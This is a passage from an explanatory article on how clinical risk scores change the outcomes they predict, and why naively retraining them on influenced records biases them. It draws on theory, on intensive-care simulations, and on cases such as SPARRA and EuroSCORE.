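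In the example with risks of 50% and 10%, the stable score is 36% but the performatively optimal score under squared error is 39%:

| Score shown to doctors | Patients treated | Patients with the event | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% (stable) | 36% | 36% | 0.230 |
| 39% (performatively optimal) | 39% | 34% | 0.228 |
| 50% (the untreated risk) | 50% | 30% | 0.250 |
| 100% | 100% | 10% | 0.900 |

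The optimal score slightly overstates the risk. This leads to a little more treatment, which makes events rarer and so easier to predict, and that improvement outweighs the calibration error. The score is optimal only for prediction, and the score with the fewest events is the worst predictor in the table. A hospital that wants to prevent events therefore can't rely on either goal unless its loss counts the events and the costs of treatment.

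*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, confirms that a model can be stable without being optimal, and vice versa. Perdomo and colleagues show that the distance between the coefficients of a stable model and an optimal one is at most 2Lε/γ, where ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model, L how quickly the loss changes with the data, and γ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. If people hardly react to predictions, the two models are nearly the same. Otherwise, stable models can be far from optimal, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, where they develop methods for directly minimizing the loss of the model in use.

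Perdomo and colleagues also prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

εβ/γ < 1

where β measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes. In words, a small change in the model must cause only a small change in the data, and the loss must be smooth and sharply curved enough to pin down the best coefficients. If any of these requirements fails, retraining may never converge. The reasoning is the same as in Theorem 1, since both conditions ensure that each retraining brings any two starting points closer together.

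Perdomo and colleagues' result also covers self-fulfilling predictions, which Theorem 1 leaves out. If a high predicted risk of death leads doctors to withdraw treatment, h slopes upwards and can cross the diagonal more than once. Two hospitals with identical patients could then settle on different scores, each accurate at its own hospital, because one hospital's initial score predicted higher risk.

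Cutoffs violate the condition. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 when the prediction is at least ½ and 1 when it is lower. With repeated retraining, the prediction alternates between 1 and 0, as it does for drug D, and no stable model exists.

### What retraining converges to

Research since 2025 has mostly studied what is achievable when people respond strongly or abruptly to predictions. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that accurate prediction is always possible, however predictions influence the data, but finds that these predictions are often undesirable. For example, the stable score of 36% is accurate, but few doctors would want it.

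Finding a stable model can also be very hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the difficulty rises abruptly once εβ/γ exceeds 1. The problem is then as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, which is unlikely to have a fast solution method. This is the worst case for models with many interacting coefficients. For a single group of patients with a smooth, decreasing h, the fixed point is easy to find if analysts know h. In a clinic they usually don't, and they learn one point on the curve each time they replace the score.

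*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) handles both cutoffs and strong responses by using many models instead of one. Analysts refit the model to all the records collected so far, keep every version, and choose one at random for each prediction. As the number of versions grows, this mixture becomes stable however people respond, meaning that no single model would have predicted better on average.

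If analysts refitted the score in the drug D example to all past records, with 1,000 patients a year, the successive scores would instead be 40%, 32%, 29%, 32%, 30%, 29% and 31%, approaching the doctors' 30% cutoff. This partly answers a question Liley and colleagues left open about what happens when analysts pool data from every epoch. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) also found that using data from earlier rounds speeds up convergence.

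The steady scores would be misleading, though. Doctors would still stop the drug in years when the score was just above 30% and continue it in other years, so the admission rate would keep jumping between 24% and 40%. A score near 30% would match the average rate over many years but not the rate in any single year. If versions were drawn at random instead, two patients with identical records could receive different scores and different care.

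The method also requires many versions of the score. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) greatly reduces the number, but it still grows roughly in proportion to the number of coefficients. For a score with dozens of coefficients that analysts replace once a year, the process could take decades. Farina and Perdomo also show that when εβ/γ is at most 1, averaging the versions' coefficients gives a single stable model, so nobody has to draw a version at random. They name medicine as a field where this condition fails, because doctors often treat patients whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold.

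Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives a more optimistic account, based on a simple model of the response:

event rate = s + c × score

Here s is the part of the risk that does not depend on the score, and c is the strength of the feedback. The stable score is s/(1 − c). In the earlier example, s is 50% and c is −0.4, which gives 36% again. If c is the same for everyone, the stable scores are proportional to s, so retraining gets the absolute risks wrong but still ranks patients correctly.

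That would suit a health service that uses a score only to rank patients, but few treatments help everyone equally. Suppose a second group has a 40% risk that no treatment can reduce. Their c is 0 and their stable score stays at 40%, which is higher than the 36% score of the patients whose risk treatment could cut from 50% to 10%. Doctors who had time for only one group and chose by score would pick the group they can't help. Hardt's extension to unequal feedback allows for this, because it rescales each patient's risk by a different factor.

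When feedback is too strong for retraining to converge, Hardt adds a penalty, δ, that shrinks every prediction towards zero. The scores then converge if c lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, but they are poorly calibrated. With a penalty of 1, the stable score in the example would fall from 36% to 21%, while 42% of patients would have the event. Analysts who know c can convert the shrunken score back into the original stable score.

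Hardt also shows how to estimate c from three successive scores. In the example, the scores 30%, 38% and 34.8% rise by 8 points and then fall by 3.2, so c is −3.2/8, or −0.4. Then s = 38% + 0.4 × 30% = 50%, which is the untreated risk, even though none of the three scores was close to it.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues showed that the risk without a score cannot be determined from records collected while the score is in use. Hardt's method is consistent with this result because it adds the assumption that the response is a straight line and stays the same over time. A treatment cutoff breaks the straight-line assumption, and Hardt notes that if s or c drifts between versions, the ratio of successive changes no longer gives c. Also, s is the event rate when doctors see a score of zero, which equals the risk without the score only if doctors would treat those patients the same way when they had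 no score.

### Adding new scores to old ones

Liley and colleagues also consider keeping the old scores in use alongside each new one, a strategy they call successive adjuvancy. Doctors act on ρ₀, then on ρ₁, and so on up to the latest score. Each score estimates the risk that remains after doctors have acted on all the earlier ones, which is the situation in which they use it.

For drug D, doctors would see the score of 40% and stop the drug in 800 patients. They would then see the second score of 24%, the average risk remaining in the group, and decide whether to do anything more. Version 4 of SPARRA would have needed a similar arrangement.

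Liley and colleagues analyse the long-run behaviour only for one actionable covariate and no latent ones. They assume that doctors would leave a patient's treatment unchanged at only one level of risk, called the equivocal risk. Every patient's risk then converges to that level if risk and interventions change slowly enough near it (Theorem 2). Suppose the equivocal risk is 20% and each round of intervention moves a patient's risk halfway there. A risk of 60% falls to 40%, 30% and then 25%, while a risk of 10% rises to 15% and then 17.5% as doctors shift care to other patients.

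A health service may or may not want to bring everyone to the same risk, and Liley and colleagues point out that the cost could be arbitrarily large. Successive adjuvancy may also fail to make the scores converge. When a new score replaces the old one, h always slopes downwards, so the scores can only settle or alternate. Under successive adjuvancy, the function that leads from one score to the next can fall in some places and rise in others, and the scores can then behave chaotically, never settling into a repeating pattern. Liley and colleagues illustrate two intervention rules, one of which led to convergence for all patients and the other to chaos for some.

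This analysis appears only in the preprint. Liley and colleagues cut it from the version they submitted for length, so it was not peer reviewed. They also concede that the strategy may be impractical, since it repeats the same kinds of intervention. By the fifth version of the score, a GP would have to work through five scores in order, acting on each before looking at the next.

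## What simulations of retraining show

Theory gives the direction of the bias but not its size in a real group of patients. To estimate the size by simulation, researchers take patient records, assume how often doctors act on a score and how often that helps, change the outcomes to match, and retrain the score. They can then compare the retrained score with one that nobody acted on, which a working hospital can't do. But because the researchers choose the strength of the feedback, they can't use the simulation to measure how much feedback a real hospital has.

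### A better method that looks worse

The miscalibration that Liley and colleagues describe can make a better statistical method look worse than the crude one it replaces. Suppose a crude method had put the risk for drug D at 34%, when the risk without the score is 40%. Doctors would still have acted, because 34% is above their 30% cutoff. A logistic regression fitted to the next year's records would then estimate 24%, which is 16 points too low, compared with 6 points too low for the crude method.

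A team that upgraded from a crude method to logistic regression could therefore see accuracy fall, blame the new method and go back to the old one.

Retraining could also make some patients look too safe and others too ill if staff moved care from patients with low scores to patients with high ones. For drug D, retraining only made patients look too safe.

### Retraining a mortality model in intensive care

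*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2023) uses real records from 130,000 intensive care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Its models use demographic data, vital signs and laboratory results to class each patient as high-risk or low-risk. The preprint, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), describes the methods in more detail.

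To simulate a useful model, the researchers took the patients it had flagged who had died and changed a share of their records from "died" to "survived". They called this share the effective intervention rate and tried values from 5% to 75%. The rate combines adherence with effectiveness, so 5% could mean that doctors act on half of the correct flags and save one in ten of those patients.

In the simulation, using the model also harmed some patients. Of those it had correctly classed as low-risk, 1% died of neglect because staff trusted the model too much or had moved resources to other patients.

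To simulate retraining, Vaid and colleagues split the records into ten consecutive periods. They fitted a model to one period, simulated its use in the next, retrained it on data that included the altered outcomes, and repeated this through the last period. After each update, they reset the cutoff so that the model flagged 90% of the patients who died. With sensitivity fixed, a less accurate model has to flag more survivors to find the same share of deaths, so its specificity falls.

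Retraining the mortality model once reduced its specificity by 9% to 39% in relative terms. The largest loss was a drop from 44% to 27% in the Boston data, at an effective intervention rate of only 5%. The AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. Performance roughly levelled off after two or three retrainings, and the retrained models tended to underestimate risk, as the causal model predicts.

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients die. A model with 90% sensitivity flags 90 of those 100, and every flag among the 900 survivors is a false alarm.

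| | Specificity without feedback | Specificity with feedback | Extra false alarms per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one retraining, 5% rate | 44% | 27% | 153 |
| Average over all retrainings, 5% rate | 60% | 48% | 108 |
| Average over all retrainings, 50% rate | 60% | 41% | 171 |

In the first row, doctors would have to check 747 flagged patients instead of 594 to find the same 90 who will die, an increase of 153 false alarms. The smallest published loss, 9%, would lower specificity from 44% to about 40% and add about 36 false alarms.

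### Why so little feedback does so much damage

A 39% loss is surprisingly large for a 5% rate, which changes only 4 or 5 outcomes among the 90 correctly flagged deaths per 1,000 patients. The neglect that Vaid and colleagues assumed probably explains much of the loss.

At a specificity of 44%, the model leaves 396 survivors unflagged. If 1% of them instead die of neglect, that adds about 4 deaths to the 10 the model had already missed, for a total of 14 among 406 unflagged patients. Restoring 90% sensitivity requires lowering the cutoff enough to catch about 4 of the 14. If those deaths were spread evenly through the group, that would take flagging almost 120 more patients. Without neglect, the same calculation gives fewer than 20.

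This is a rough estimate, and it assumes that the researchers set the cutoff using the altered outcomes. But the averages in the table fit it. With neglect held at 1%, specificity fell by 12 percentage points at a 5% rate and by only 7 more at a 50% rate. Vaid and colleagues write that retraining impairs a model even with little or no neglect, but their main results include neglect. The 39% is therefore a poor guide to the effect of preventing 5% of these deaths alone.

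Part of the loss may also come from measuring accuracy against outcomes that interventions have changed. In the simulations in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, the AUROC of an unchanged model fell as interventions became more frequent and effective.

Vaid and colleagues tried two remedies, adding a covariate that showed whether doctors had acted on a prediction for each patient, and dropping the patients for whom they had from the training data. Both improved the retrained models, but neither fully restored specificity. The models relied too heavily on the covariate, and dropping patients left fewer deaths to learn from. Dropping treated patients also leaves neglected patients in the data, because no one acted on a flag for them.

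Both remedies require a hospital to record when a prediction changes a patient's care, which Vaid and colleagues urge hospitals to start doing. They also advise developers to simulate their updating strategy at each site before introducing a model there, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time*.

### How one model spoils the data for another

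A hospital can have this problem without retraining a model. Acute kidney injury sometimes leads to death, so a model that helps doctors prevent kidney injuries also prevents some deaths. The hospital's records then contain patients who arrived with dangerous test results and survived. If analysts later use those records to build their first mortality model, that model will underestimate how dangerous the test results are, even if the analysts have never heard of the kidney model.

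Vaid and colleagues simulated this with the New York data. Of 1,074 deaths in the training records, 404 came within 72 hours of a kidney injury. Interventions prompted by the kidney model prevented 18 of these deaths at an effective intervention rate of 5%, and 185 at a rate of 50%. The new mortality model's specificity fell from 63% to 58% at the lower rate and to 54% at the higher rate. If 100 of every 1,000 patients die, these drops add 45 and 81 false alarms per 1,000 patients. The AUROC never fell by more than about 0.03.

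These losses are smaller than those from retraining. Neglect has little effect here because it applies to only 1% of the patients whose kidney injury the first model missed.

The new mortality model tended to overestimate risk. This does not fit the explanation, because removing deaths from the training data should have made the model underestimate risk. The simulation therefore supports the general warning about linked outcomes better than it supports any prediction about the direction of the error.

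Sepsis and pneumonia can also lead to death, so models for those conditions would further reduce the number of deaths in the records. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* points out that nobody knows all the links between outcomes. Data from any patient whose care a model has influenced may therefore be unsuitable for training other models.

In a third scenario, doctors used a kidney injury model and a mortality model together, without retraining either. Acting on one prediction changes the patient's condition, so the researchers counted the other model's earlier prediction as invalid. They defined effective accuracy as the share of all predictions that were valid and correct. Each model reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

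The upper figure of 28% comes from the highest adherence Vaid and colleagues tried, 75%, at which the mortality model's effective accuracy fell from 49% to 35%. The drop is largely due to how effective accuracy is defined, because every invalid prediction counts as a failure, and at 75% adherence 6,962 of the 23,053 mortality predictions (30%) had become invalid. A prediction made before a treatment may still be roughly right afterwards. Vaid and colleagues recommend recalculating every relevant prediction whenever a patient's treatment changes, which is sensible even if 28% is too high.

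### When the records copy the model's mistakes

Feedback can also add events to the records instead of removing them. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) study a self-fulfilling prophecy in intensive care. A model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors switch the patient to palliative care, and the patient dies, so the record matches the mistaken prediction.

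In this scenario, the patient really dies, so doctors label the outcome correctly. In the simulation, however, the researchers replace the true outcome with the model's false prediction, so the results would apply equally to doctors who copied a model's wrong diagnosis into the notes.

The same researchers returned to the problem in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), but excluded prevented events, which they called "fundamentally a different phenomenon" that needs different methods.

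An intensive care unit could have both kinds of feedback at once. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that warns when patients with sepsis are at risk of dangerously low blood pressure, which doctors can prevent with fluids and hydrocortisone. Retraining would lower that model's estimates but raise those of a mortality model used to choose patients for palliative care.

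For the 2020 simulation, Adam and colleagues used 31,269 stays from an earlier version of the Boston database, in which about 10% of patients died. They trained a model on the first two years of data and updated it every year until 2019. Without feedback, the updated model was much more accurate than one that was never updated, but with feedback it was less accurate.

Another experiment began with a logistic regression that wrongly flagged 20% of survivors. This false positive rate kept rising over 50 updates, while the AUROC stayed about the same. The false deaths had raised everyone's estimated risk without much changing how patients ranked, so a hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have missed the rise in false positives.

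These results assume that doctors follow every prediction of death. In a group of 1,000 patients with 100 deaths, a model with a 20% false positive rate would wrongly flag 180 of the 900 patients who would otherwise survive. If all 180 then died, deaths would nearly triple, to 280, and a hospital would be very unlikely to keep retraining as usual. Adam and colleagues call their study a worst-case analysis. Vaid and colleagues criticize it for assuming unrealistic neglect and rigid obedience to wrong predictions.

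Adam and colleagues also simulated doctors who follow only 50% to 90% of the mistaken flags, and the damage built up more slowly. In another version, doctors trusted the model less as its false positive rate rose. This protected an XGBoost model but not a random forest. The researchers calculated trust from uncorrupted records, which real doctors wouldn't have.

### Choices that make the damage better or worse

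The 2022 paper mostly keeps the worst case, in which every false positive comes true, and asks what developers can do about it. Adam and colleagues found that three choices matter:

- **The cutoff.** Choosing the cutoff with the best F1 score, a common summary of accuracy, gave a false positive rate of 19%. A more cautious cutoff, with a rate of 9%, was slightly worse by that measure at first but led to more accurate models in later years.
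- **The complexity of the model.** With an initial false positive rate of 20%, neural networks with several layers deteriorated much faster than logistic regression, because they can fit false outcomes more closely. At 10%, complexity made no clear difference.
- **The use of old records.** Retraining more often did no extra harm when analysts kept all the earlier data. It did harm when they kept only a recent window, because false outcomes then made up more of the training set.

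The last finding conflicts with common advice about drift. Adam and colleagues cite earlier work on the same hospital's data in which refitting to the past year alone worked best, because the model adapted quickly to a new records system. The same strategy was one of the worst in their own 2020 simulation. So an analyst who doesn't know whether drift or feedback caused a fall in accuracy can't tell which records to keep.

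The most effective remedy was simply to drop every patient the model had flagged. This worked almost as well as knowing exactly which outcomes were false, and better than dropping only the patients with the least certain predictions. In this simulation, only flagged patients had false outcomes, and the original training data still contained plenty of genuine deaths. Vaid and colleagues had less success with a similar remedy, perhaps because neglect had also changed outcomes among unflagged patients.

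Hospitals often test a model in a silent trial, running it on current patients without showing anyone the predictions. Adam and colleagues point out that a silent trial can't reveal feedback, because no one can act on the predictions.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Every loss that Vaid and colleagues report depends on how often doctors act on predictions and, in the first two scenarios, on how often they save the patient. Vaid and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals rarely know either number in advance. The results of Adam and colleagues depend on how often doctors follow a wrong prediction and how often the patient then dies.

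Simulated doctors are also simpler than real ones, because a single effective intervention rate does not capture how doctors choose whom to treat. If they mostly save younger patients, for example, retraining will distort the effect of age more than that of other covariates. Vaid and colleagues also simulated only models that make yes-or-no predictions. They expect models that output a probability to cause similar problems, but they did not test one because doctors can interpret a probability in too many ways.

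Simulations can still rule out some general claims, such as that retraining is always safe. In each of these studies, retraining reduced accuracy in at least one case. Vaid and colleagues go further in the abstract of their 2023 paper, concluding that no updating approach seems to work everywhere in simulated intensive care. They tested a limited set of remedies at two health systems, so their conclusion is a reasonable warning to developers but does not prove that no such approach exists.

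### Retraining on records that no model has influenced

A recent Australian simulation seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) studied 589,310 emergency department visits at a Perth-area hospital. Their model uses what the triage nurse records on arrival to predict whether the patient will need admission. They trained it on visits from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on each quarter from 2018 to 2023.

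| | No retraining | Retrained every six months | Retrained every quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean AUROC | 0.875 | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Average error in daily bed forecast | 7.4 beds | 4.0 beds | 4.5 beds |
| Calibration error | 0.047 | 0.026 | 0.028 |

Retraining improved all three measures, and the gap between the retrained models and the original grew over the six years. Retraining every quarter was no better than retraining every six months. Even with retraining, the bed forecasts got worse over time, and the worst quarter coincided with Western Australia's first major wave of COVID-19. Each retraining used all the earlier data, so a sudden recent change had little weight.

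Williams and colleagues replayed old visits on a computer, and no nurse or doctor at the hospital saw a prediction, so the records cannot contain any effect of the model. Patients' complaints and patterns of repeat visits changed between 2018 and 2023, and retraining adapted the model to those changes. Similarly, yearly updating helped in the simulation by Adam and colleagues when there was no feedback.

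*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (2022) notes that researchers have developed and tested updating methods mainly on research databases, where the model being updated has not affected anyone's care. These data can show how well a method corrects drift, but not how it affects a score that is already improving care.

If the Perth hospital started using the model, feedback could raise or lower admissions, because doctors decide whom to admit. A doctor who sees that a patient will probably need a bed might be quicker to admit, and the records would then match the prediction. A forecast of a full hospital might instead lead doctors to send borderline patients home. Williams and colleagues intend the model for bed managers, who would see only the expected total for the department, which should weaken the first effect more than the second.

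## What records of real care show

To see the whole bias in real care, researchers would have to follow one score from when doctors first respond to it until a retrained version replaces it. The best-known cases each cover only part of this sequence.

### Pneumonia and asthma

The finding that asthma appeared to protect pneumonia patients goes back to *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997). The researchers fitted eight kinds of model to data from 9,847 hospital patients and tested them on another 4,352. The models used what doctors found when a patient first arrived to predict whether the patient would die. The aim was to help doctors decide whether to treat someone in hospital or at home.

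Patients with asthma did well because hospitals often gave them intensive care. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 15% would die with ordinary care and 5% with intensive care. A model that puts their risk at 5% will be accurate for later patients who get the same intensive care. The study's main measure was the error in predicted survival, so if hospitals treated the test patients the same way, a model that had learned the asthma pattern would have looked more accurate.

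People spotted this pattern because it contradicted what doctors knew about asthma. Caruana, one of the 1997 researchers, said in the talk *Intelligible Machine Learning for HealthCare* that surprising patterns in the pneumonia data had kept complex models from being deployed. Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to pneumonia in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, using models people can inspect. These models add up a separate curve for each covariate, so an analyst can look at the effect of asthma alone and remove it.

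A score's effect on its own records would be harder to spot. For drug D, naive retraining cut the coefficient from 0.98 to 0.23. Because the coefficient is still positive, the drug still looks harmful, and a doctor who inspected the model would see nothing obviously wrong. Removing the term would increase the error, because the model would then treat the drug as harmless.

The pneumonia case is good evidence that treatment can reverse the apparent effect of a covariate in real records. It is only indirect evidence about retraining, because no score had prompted the intensive care. The complex models that might have sent asthma patients home did not go into use, so they harmed no patients.

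### Scores that predict too many events

A score that prevents events will overpredict, but so will an unused score if care improves for other reasons. The kidney injury models from US veterans' hospitals overestimated risk more and more, even though doctors were not responding to their predictions, because researchers fitted the models to admissions from 2003 and applied them to stored records up to 2012. Van Calster and colleagues report that the share of patients with a kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over those years, even as patients got older and more of them had a history of cancer or diabetes.

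That is a fall of about a fifth, and the models did not contribute to it. If doctors had been using one of them, the hospitals might have credited it with preventing one injury in five.

EuroSCORE is harder to interpret because surgeons could consult it. In 2001, about 73% as many patients died as the score predicted. At that ratio, the average predicted mortality of 7.6% in 2011 would have meant an actual mortality of 5.6%, but it was 2.8%. For care guided by EuroSCORE to explain the difference alone, it would have had to prevent half of all deaths. The researchers who analysed the operations credited improvements in anaesthesia, surgery and postoperative care, which may also have made surgeons more willing to operate. Feedback may have contributed, but these figures can't show how much.

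Scores for heart attack and stroke raise the same problem. Doctors prescribe statins to patients with high scores, so if a score overpredicts risk in a later group of patients, statins may be the reason. But statins can explain only a limited amount of overprediction. Suppose that a statin cuts a patient's risk by a quarter and that a score fitted before anyone took statins predicts a risk of 10%. Taking a statin would lower that risk to 7.5%, so even if every patient took one, statins would account for predictions only a third higher than the actual risk.

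| Patients taking a statin | Observed risk | Overprediction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.5% | 5% |
| 40% | 9.0% | 11% |
| 60% | 8.5% | 18% |
| 100% | 7.5% | 33% |

Even if every patient took a statin, the score would overpredict by only a third. A score that predicted twice as many events as occurred would need another explanation as well, such as healthier patients or events missing from the records.

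The score may also account for only part of the effect of statins. If 40% of patients take a statin but 25% would have taken one anyway, the score accounts for less than half of the one-point gap in the table. An increase in prescribing for other reasons is drift. A study that adjusts for all statin use removes the effects of both kinds of prescribing, so it can't show how much the score contributed.

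The adjustment is also difficult because patients who take statins tend to be those who looked most at risk, the problem Sperrin and colleagues raised in 2019. Excluding these patients leaves an unusually healthy group.

Cardiovascular scores can also perform worse in new patients for reasons unrelated to treatment. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study that tested 104 such models on new data, mostly for how well they ranked patients by risk. The median AUROC, a measure of this ranking, fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in the new data. About a third of the drop occurred because the new patients were more alike and so harder to rank.

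### SPARRA

SPARRA is the most direct case, because its developers fitted version 4 to records from 2013 to 2018, when GPs could already look up version 3 scores. Liley and colleagues could not measure how many admissions GPs had prevented by using those scores. GPs did not necessarily use the scores, which they need information governance approval to see, and any benefit depends on whether suitable care is available.

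Another calculation in the same paper suggests a rough upper limit on the bias. To estimate the value of version 4, Liley and colleagues assumed that 20% of emergency admissions are avoidable. If that is true at every level of risk, even GPs who responded perfectly to version 3 could have lowered a 50% risk only to 40%. Version 4 would then underestimate these patients' risk by at most 10 percentage points. Real GPs will have prevented fewer admissions, so the bias is probably smaller.

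The published accuracy tests can't reveal the bias. In those tests, version 4 was better calibrated when the two versions differed by more than 10 points. Suppose version 3 gives a group of patients a risk of 55%, version 4 gives them 44%, and 44% are admitted. Version 4 would match the records whether version 3 was wrong from the start or GPs used it to prevent one admission in five.

Its calibration improved most where about half of patients had an event. This range overlaps with the scores of 40 to 60 for which GPs have had incentives to review patients. Prevented admissions could explain part of the improvement if version 3 overpredicted risk in that range, but so could better statistical methods.

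The same doubt applies to the ranking. Version 4's top 50,000 included about 4,000 more people who had an event than version 3's did. Some of that advantage may come from version 4 having learned which of version 3's high-risk patients GPs could keep out of hospital, and ranking them lower. Those patients would lose care if version 4 simply replaced version 3.

As a safeguard, the developers proposed showing GPs the higher of the two scores. On these records, that was slightly less accurate than version 4 alone. However, if a GP had used version 3 to prevent an admission, version 3's higher estimate would count as an error in the test. Part of the measured loss of accuracy may therefore be the correction that the safeguard is meant to provide.

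Public Health Scotland also had to train version 4 a second time. The developers had worked in a secure environment and could not take the trained model out, in case it leaked patient data. The agency rebuilt it elsewhere from the same source data and compared the AUROC and calibration of the two copies. This was a sensible check for programming errors, but it could not detect bias in the records, because both copies would share it.

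The agency plans to calculate version 4 every month without refitting it, as it has done with version 3. Any bias would therefore last as long as version 4 stayed in use, with no retraining to change it from year to year. Version 3 has been in use for more than a decade.

Durham University's *Harnessing the power of AI to predict emergency hospital admissions* (2024) announced that Public Health Scotland would start promoting version 4 to health professionals. Vallejos Group's *Predicting emergency admissions in Scotland*, an undated project page that was still online in April 2026, says version 4 is due to be deployed soon, "replacing" version 3. The page does not mention the higher-of-two safeguard. Nobody can compare version 4's predictions with what happens to GPs' patients until GPs have used it for at least a year.

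### How often scores are updated

Many scores stay in use without any published update. Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, searched for accounts of scores in clinical use published between 2010 and the start of 2024. From 1,872 articles, they found 37 that described 56 models. Only seven of the models, or 13%, had been updated:

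| Predicted event | Models | Update | Study of the effect on care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloodstream infection in children with cancer | 2 | Deletion of covariates | Prospective |
| Death | 2 | Recalibration | Prospective |
| Hospital readmission | 1 | Recalibration | None |
| Return of an irregular heartbeat after treatment | 1 | Recalibration | None |
| Hospital discharge | 1 | Not stated | Before and after |

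None of the seven is listed as a full refit with new data, the kind of update that can single out patients the old score flagged.

The true share of updated models is probably higher than 13%, because a hospital may update a model after the article about it appears and never publish the change. Saelmans and colleagues also excluded models that predict when an event will happen, such as QRISK, which its developers retrain every year. The review therefore shows that published updates are rare, but it doesn't measure how often hospitals retrain scores without publishing the change.

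The discharge model is the only one of the 56 with both an update and a before-and-after study. According to its title, the study found that the predictions can shorten hospital stays. If staff prepare patients to leave because the model predicts they will, more of those patients will leave on time, and a naive refit will raise their predicted chance of discharge. This would be a fairly mild self-fulfilling prophecy. The developers did not state how they updated the model, so the review cannot show whether this happened.

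For other models, there is evidence about either the effect of using the model or an update to it, but not both. A US model for severe sepsis had a before-and-after study but no reported update. The readmission model was recalibrated, but no study had examined whether using it prevented readmissions. A hospital that recalibrates a model without such a study can't know whether it is correcting drift or removing a warning that works.

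A simple before-and-after study can't separate the events a score prevented from drift. Suppose 20% of flagged patients deteriorated in the year before doctors saw a score and 15% did in the year after. The five-point drop combines both effects, so researchers also need patients whose care the score did not change. If the event rate among low-scoring patients fell by a tenth over the same period, drift might account for 2 of the 5 points and the score for the other 3. This assumes drift lowered the rate in both groups by the same proportion, and that researchers calculated scores for the earlier patients in the same way.

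Patients flagged when they are at their worst may improve without help. When Liley and colleagues applied an unchanged test model to the same people on several dates, those who scored highest at first had lower scores on average later. The researchers concluded that very high risk tends to be temporary. Anyone who studies only flagged patients could mistake this recovery for a benefit of the score.

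Randomized trials avoid most of these problems, but Saelmans and colleagues found no pragmatic randomized trial (one done in ordinary care) of any of the 56 models. Researchers had assessed the effects of 38 models in some way but checked calibration in only 11 of those assessments. In the other 27, they could have missed a score that was already predicting too many events.

### Why harm would be hard to detect

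None of these cases documents a patient harmed by naive retraining. This is only weak evidence that retraining is safe, because such harm would leave few traces in ordinary records.

A review of individual patients would be unlikely to find this bias. Suppose that a patient on drug D has a retrained score of 24%, the doctor continues the drug, and the patient is later admitted to hospital. The doctor followed the score, and even if the score were accurate, about one in four patients with that score would be admitted, so the patient's notes contain no obvious mistake.

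Counting admissions in a single practice would not help much either. Among 20 patients on D, the retrained score's predicted risk of 24% means about five admissions, while the true risk of 40% means eight on average. Even if 24% were correct, a practice would see eight or more admissions about one time in 12. A national agency has enough patients to notice the excess, but it may have to wait a year for the outcomes, and much longer for a score that predicts heart attacks over ten years.

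The agency might also see that the score predicts too few admissions, assume it has drifted, and refit it, which is the usual response to drift. For drug D, refitting would raise the score to 40% again, and the problem would seem solved until the next refit.

In *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction*, Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that over 90% of AI tools approved by the US Food and Drug Administration lack prospective surveillance. They add that most risk models go into use because they predict accurately, without a rigorous study of their effects on patients.

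A recent study of a different updating problem shows that better average accuracy can hide harm to a particular group. In *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) used records of 78,475 emergency department visits to test models that predict hospital admission. They compared ordinary retraining with an update that added laboratory results, which only some patients had. With each method, they listed the 20% of patients with the highest predicted risk.

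After the update, the list included more of the patients who were later admitted. But it included only 4.2% of admitted patients without laboratory results, compared with 18.8% after ordinary retraining. At a second hospital, the figures were 4.9% and 22.6%. Missing data, not feedback, caused the difference, and the study used stored records. Still, a hospital that checked only the total would have considered the update a success. Naive retraining could likewise improve a score for most patients while underestimating the risk of those whom doctors had been treating.

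Feedback produces one pattern that drift rarely would. If a clinic treats everyone who scores above 30% and nobody below, the event rate should drop abruptly at that score. Patients who score 31% would do better than patients who score 29%, despite being slightly sicker to begin with. Care that improves for everyone would not cause a drop at the clinic's cutoff.

Researchers call a study of such a jump a regression discontinuity design. Patients just above and just below the cutoff are nearly alike except for their treatment, so the difference in their outcomes estimates its effect. Near the cutoff, a naive refit could underestimate the risk patients would face without the score by the same amount.

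Updates complicate the comparison because existing designs assume that the score and cutoff stay the same. If analysts refit a score to earlier patients' outcomes, each new patient's score depends partly on how doctors treated those earlier patients. Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues therefore recalculate each patient's score under every version of the model and cutoff, then compare patients who would have had similar scores throughout.

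The method's test used a simulated programme that refers high-risk patients for preventive care and adjusts its cutoff after every 100 patients. Near the final cutoff, referral raised attendance at a preventive visit by 24.7 percentage points, and the method estimated 24.0. But the method requires a clinic to follow its cutoff strictly, and it measures the effect only for patients close to that cutoff. It would not suit SPARRA, where GPs and patients decide together what to do about a score.

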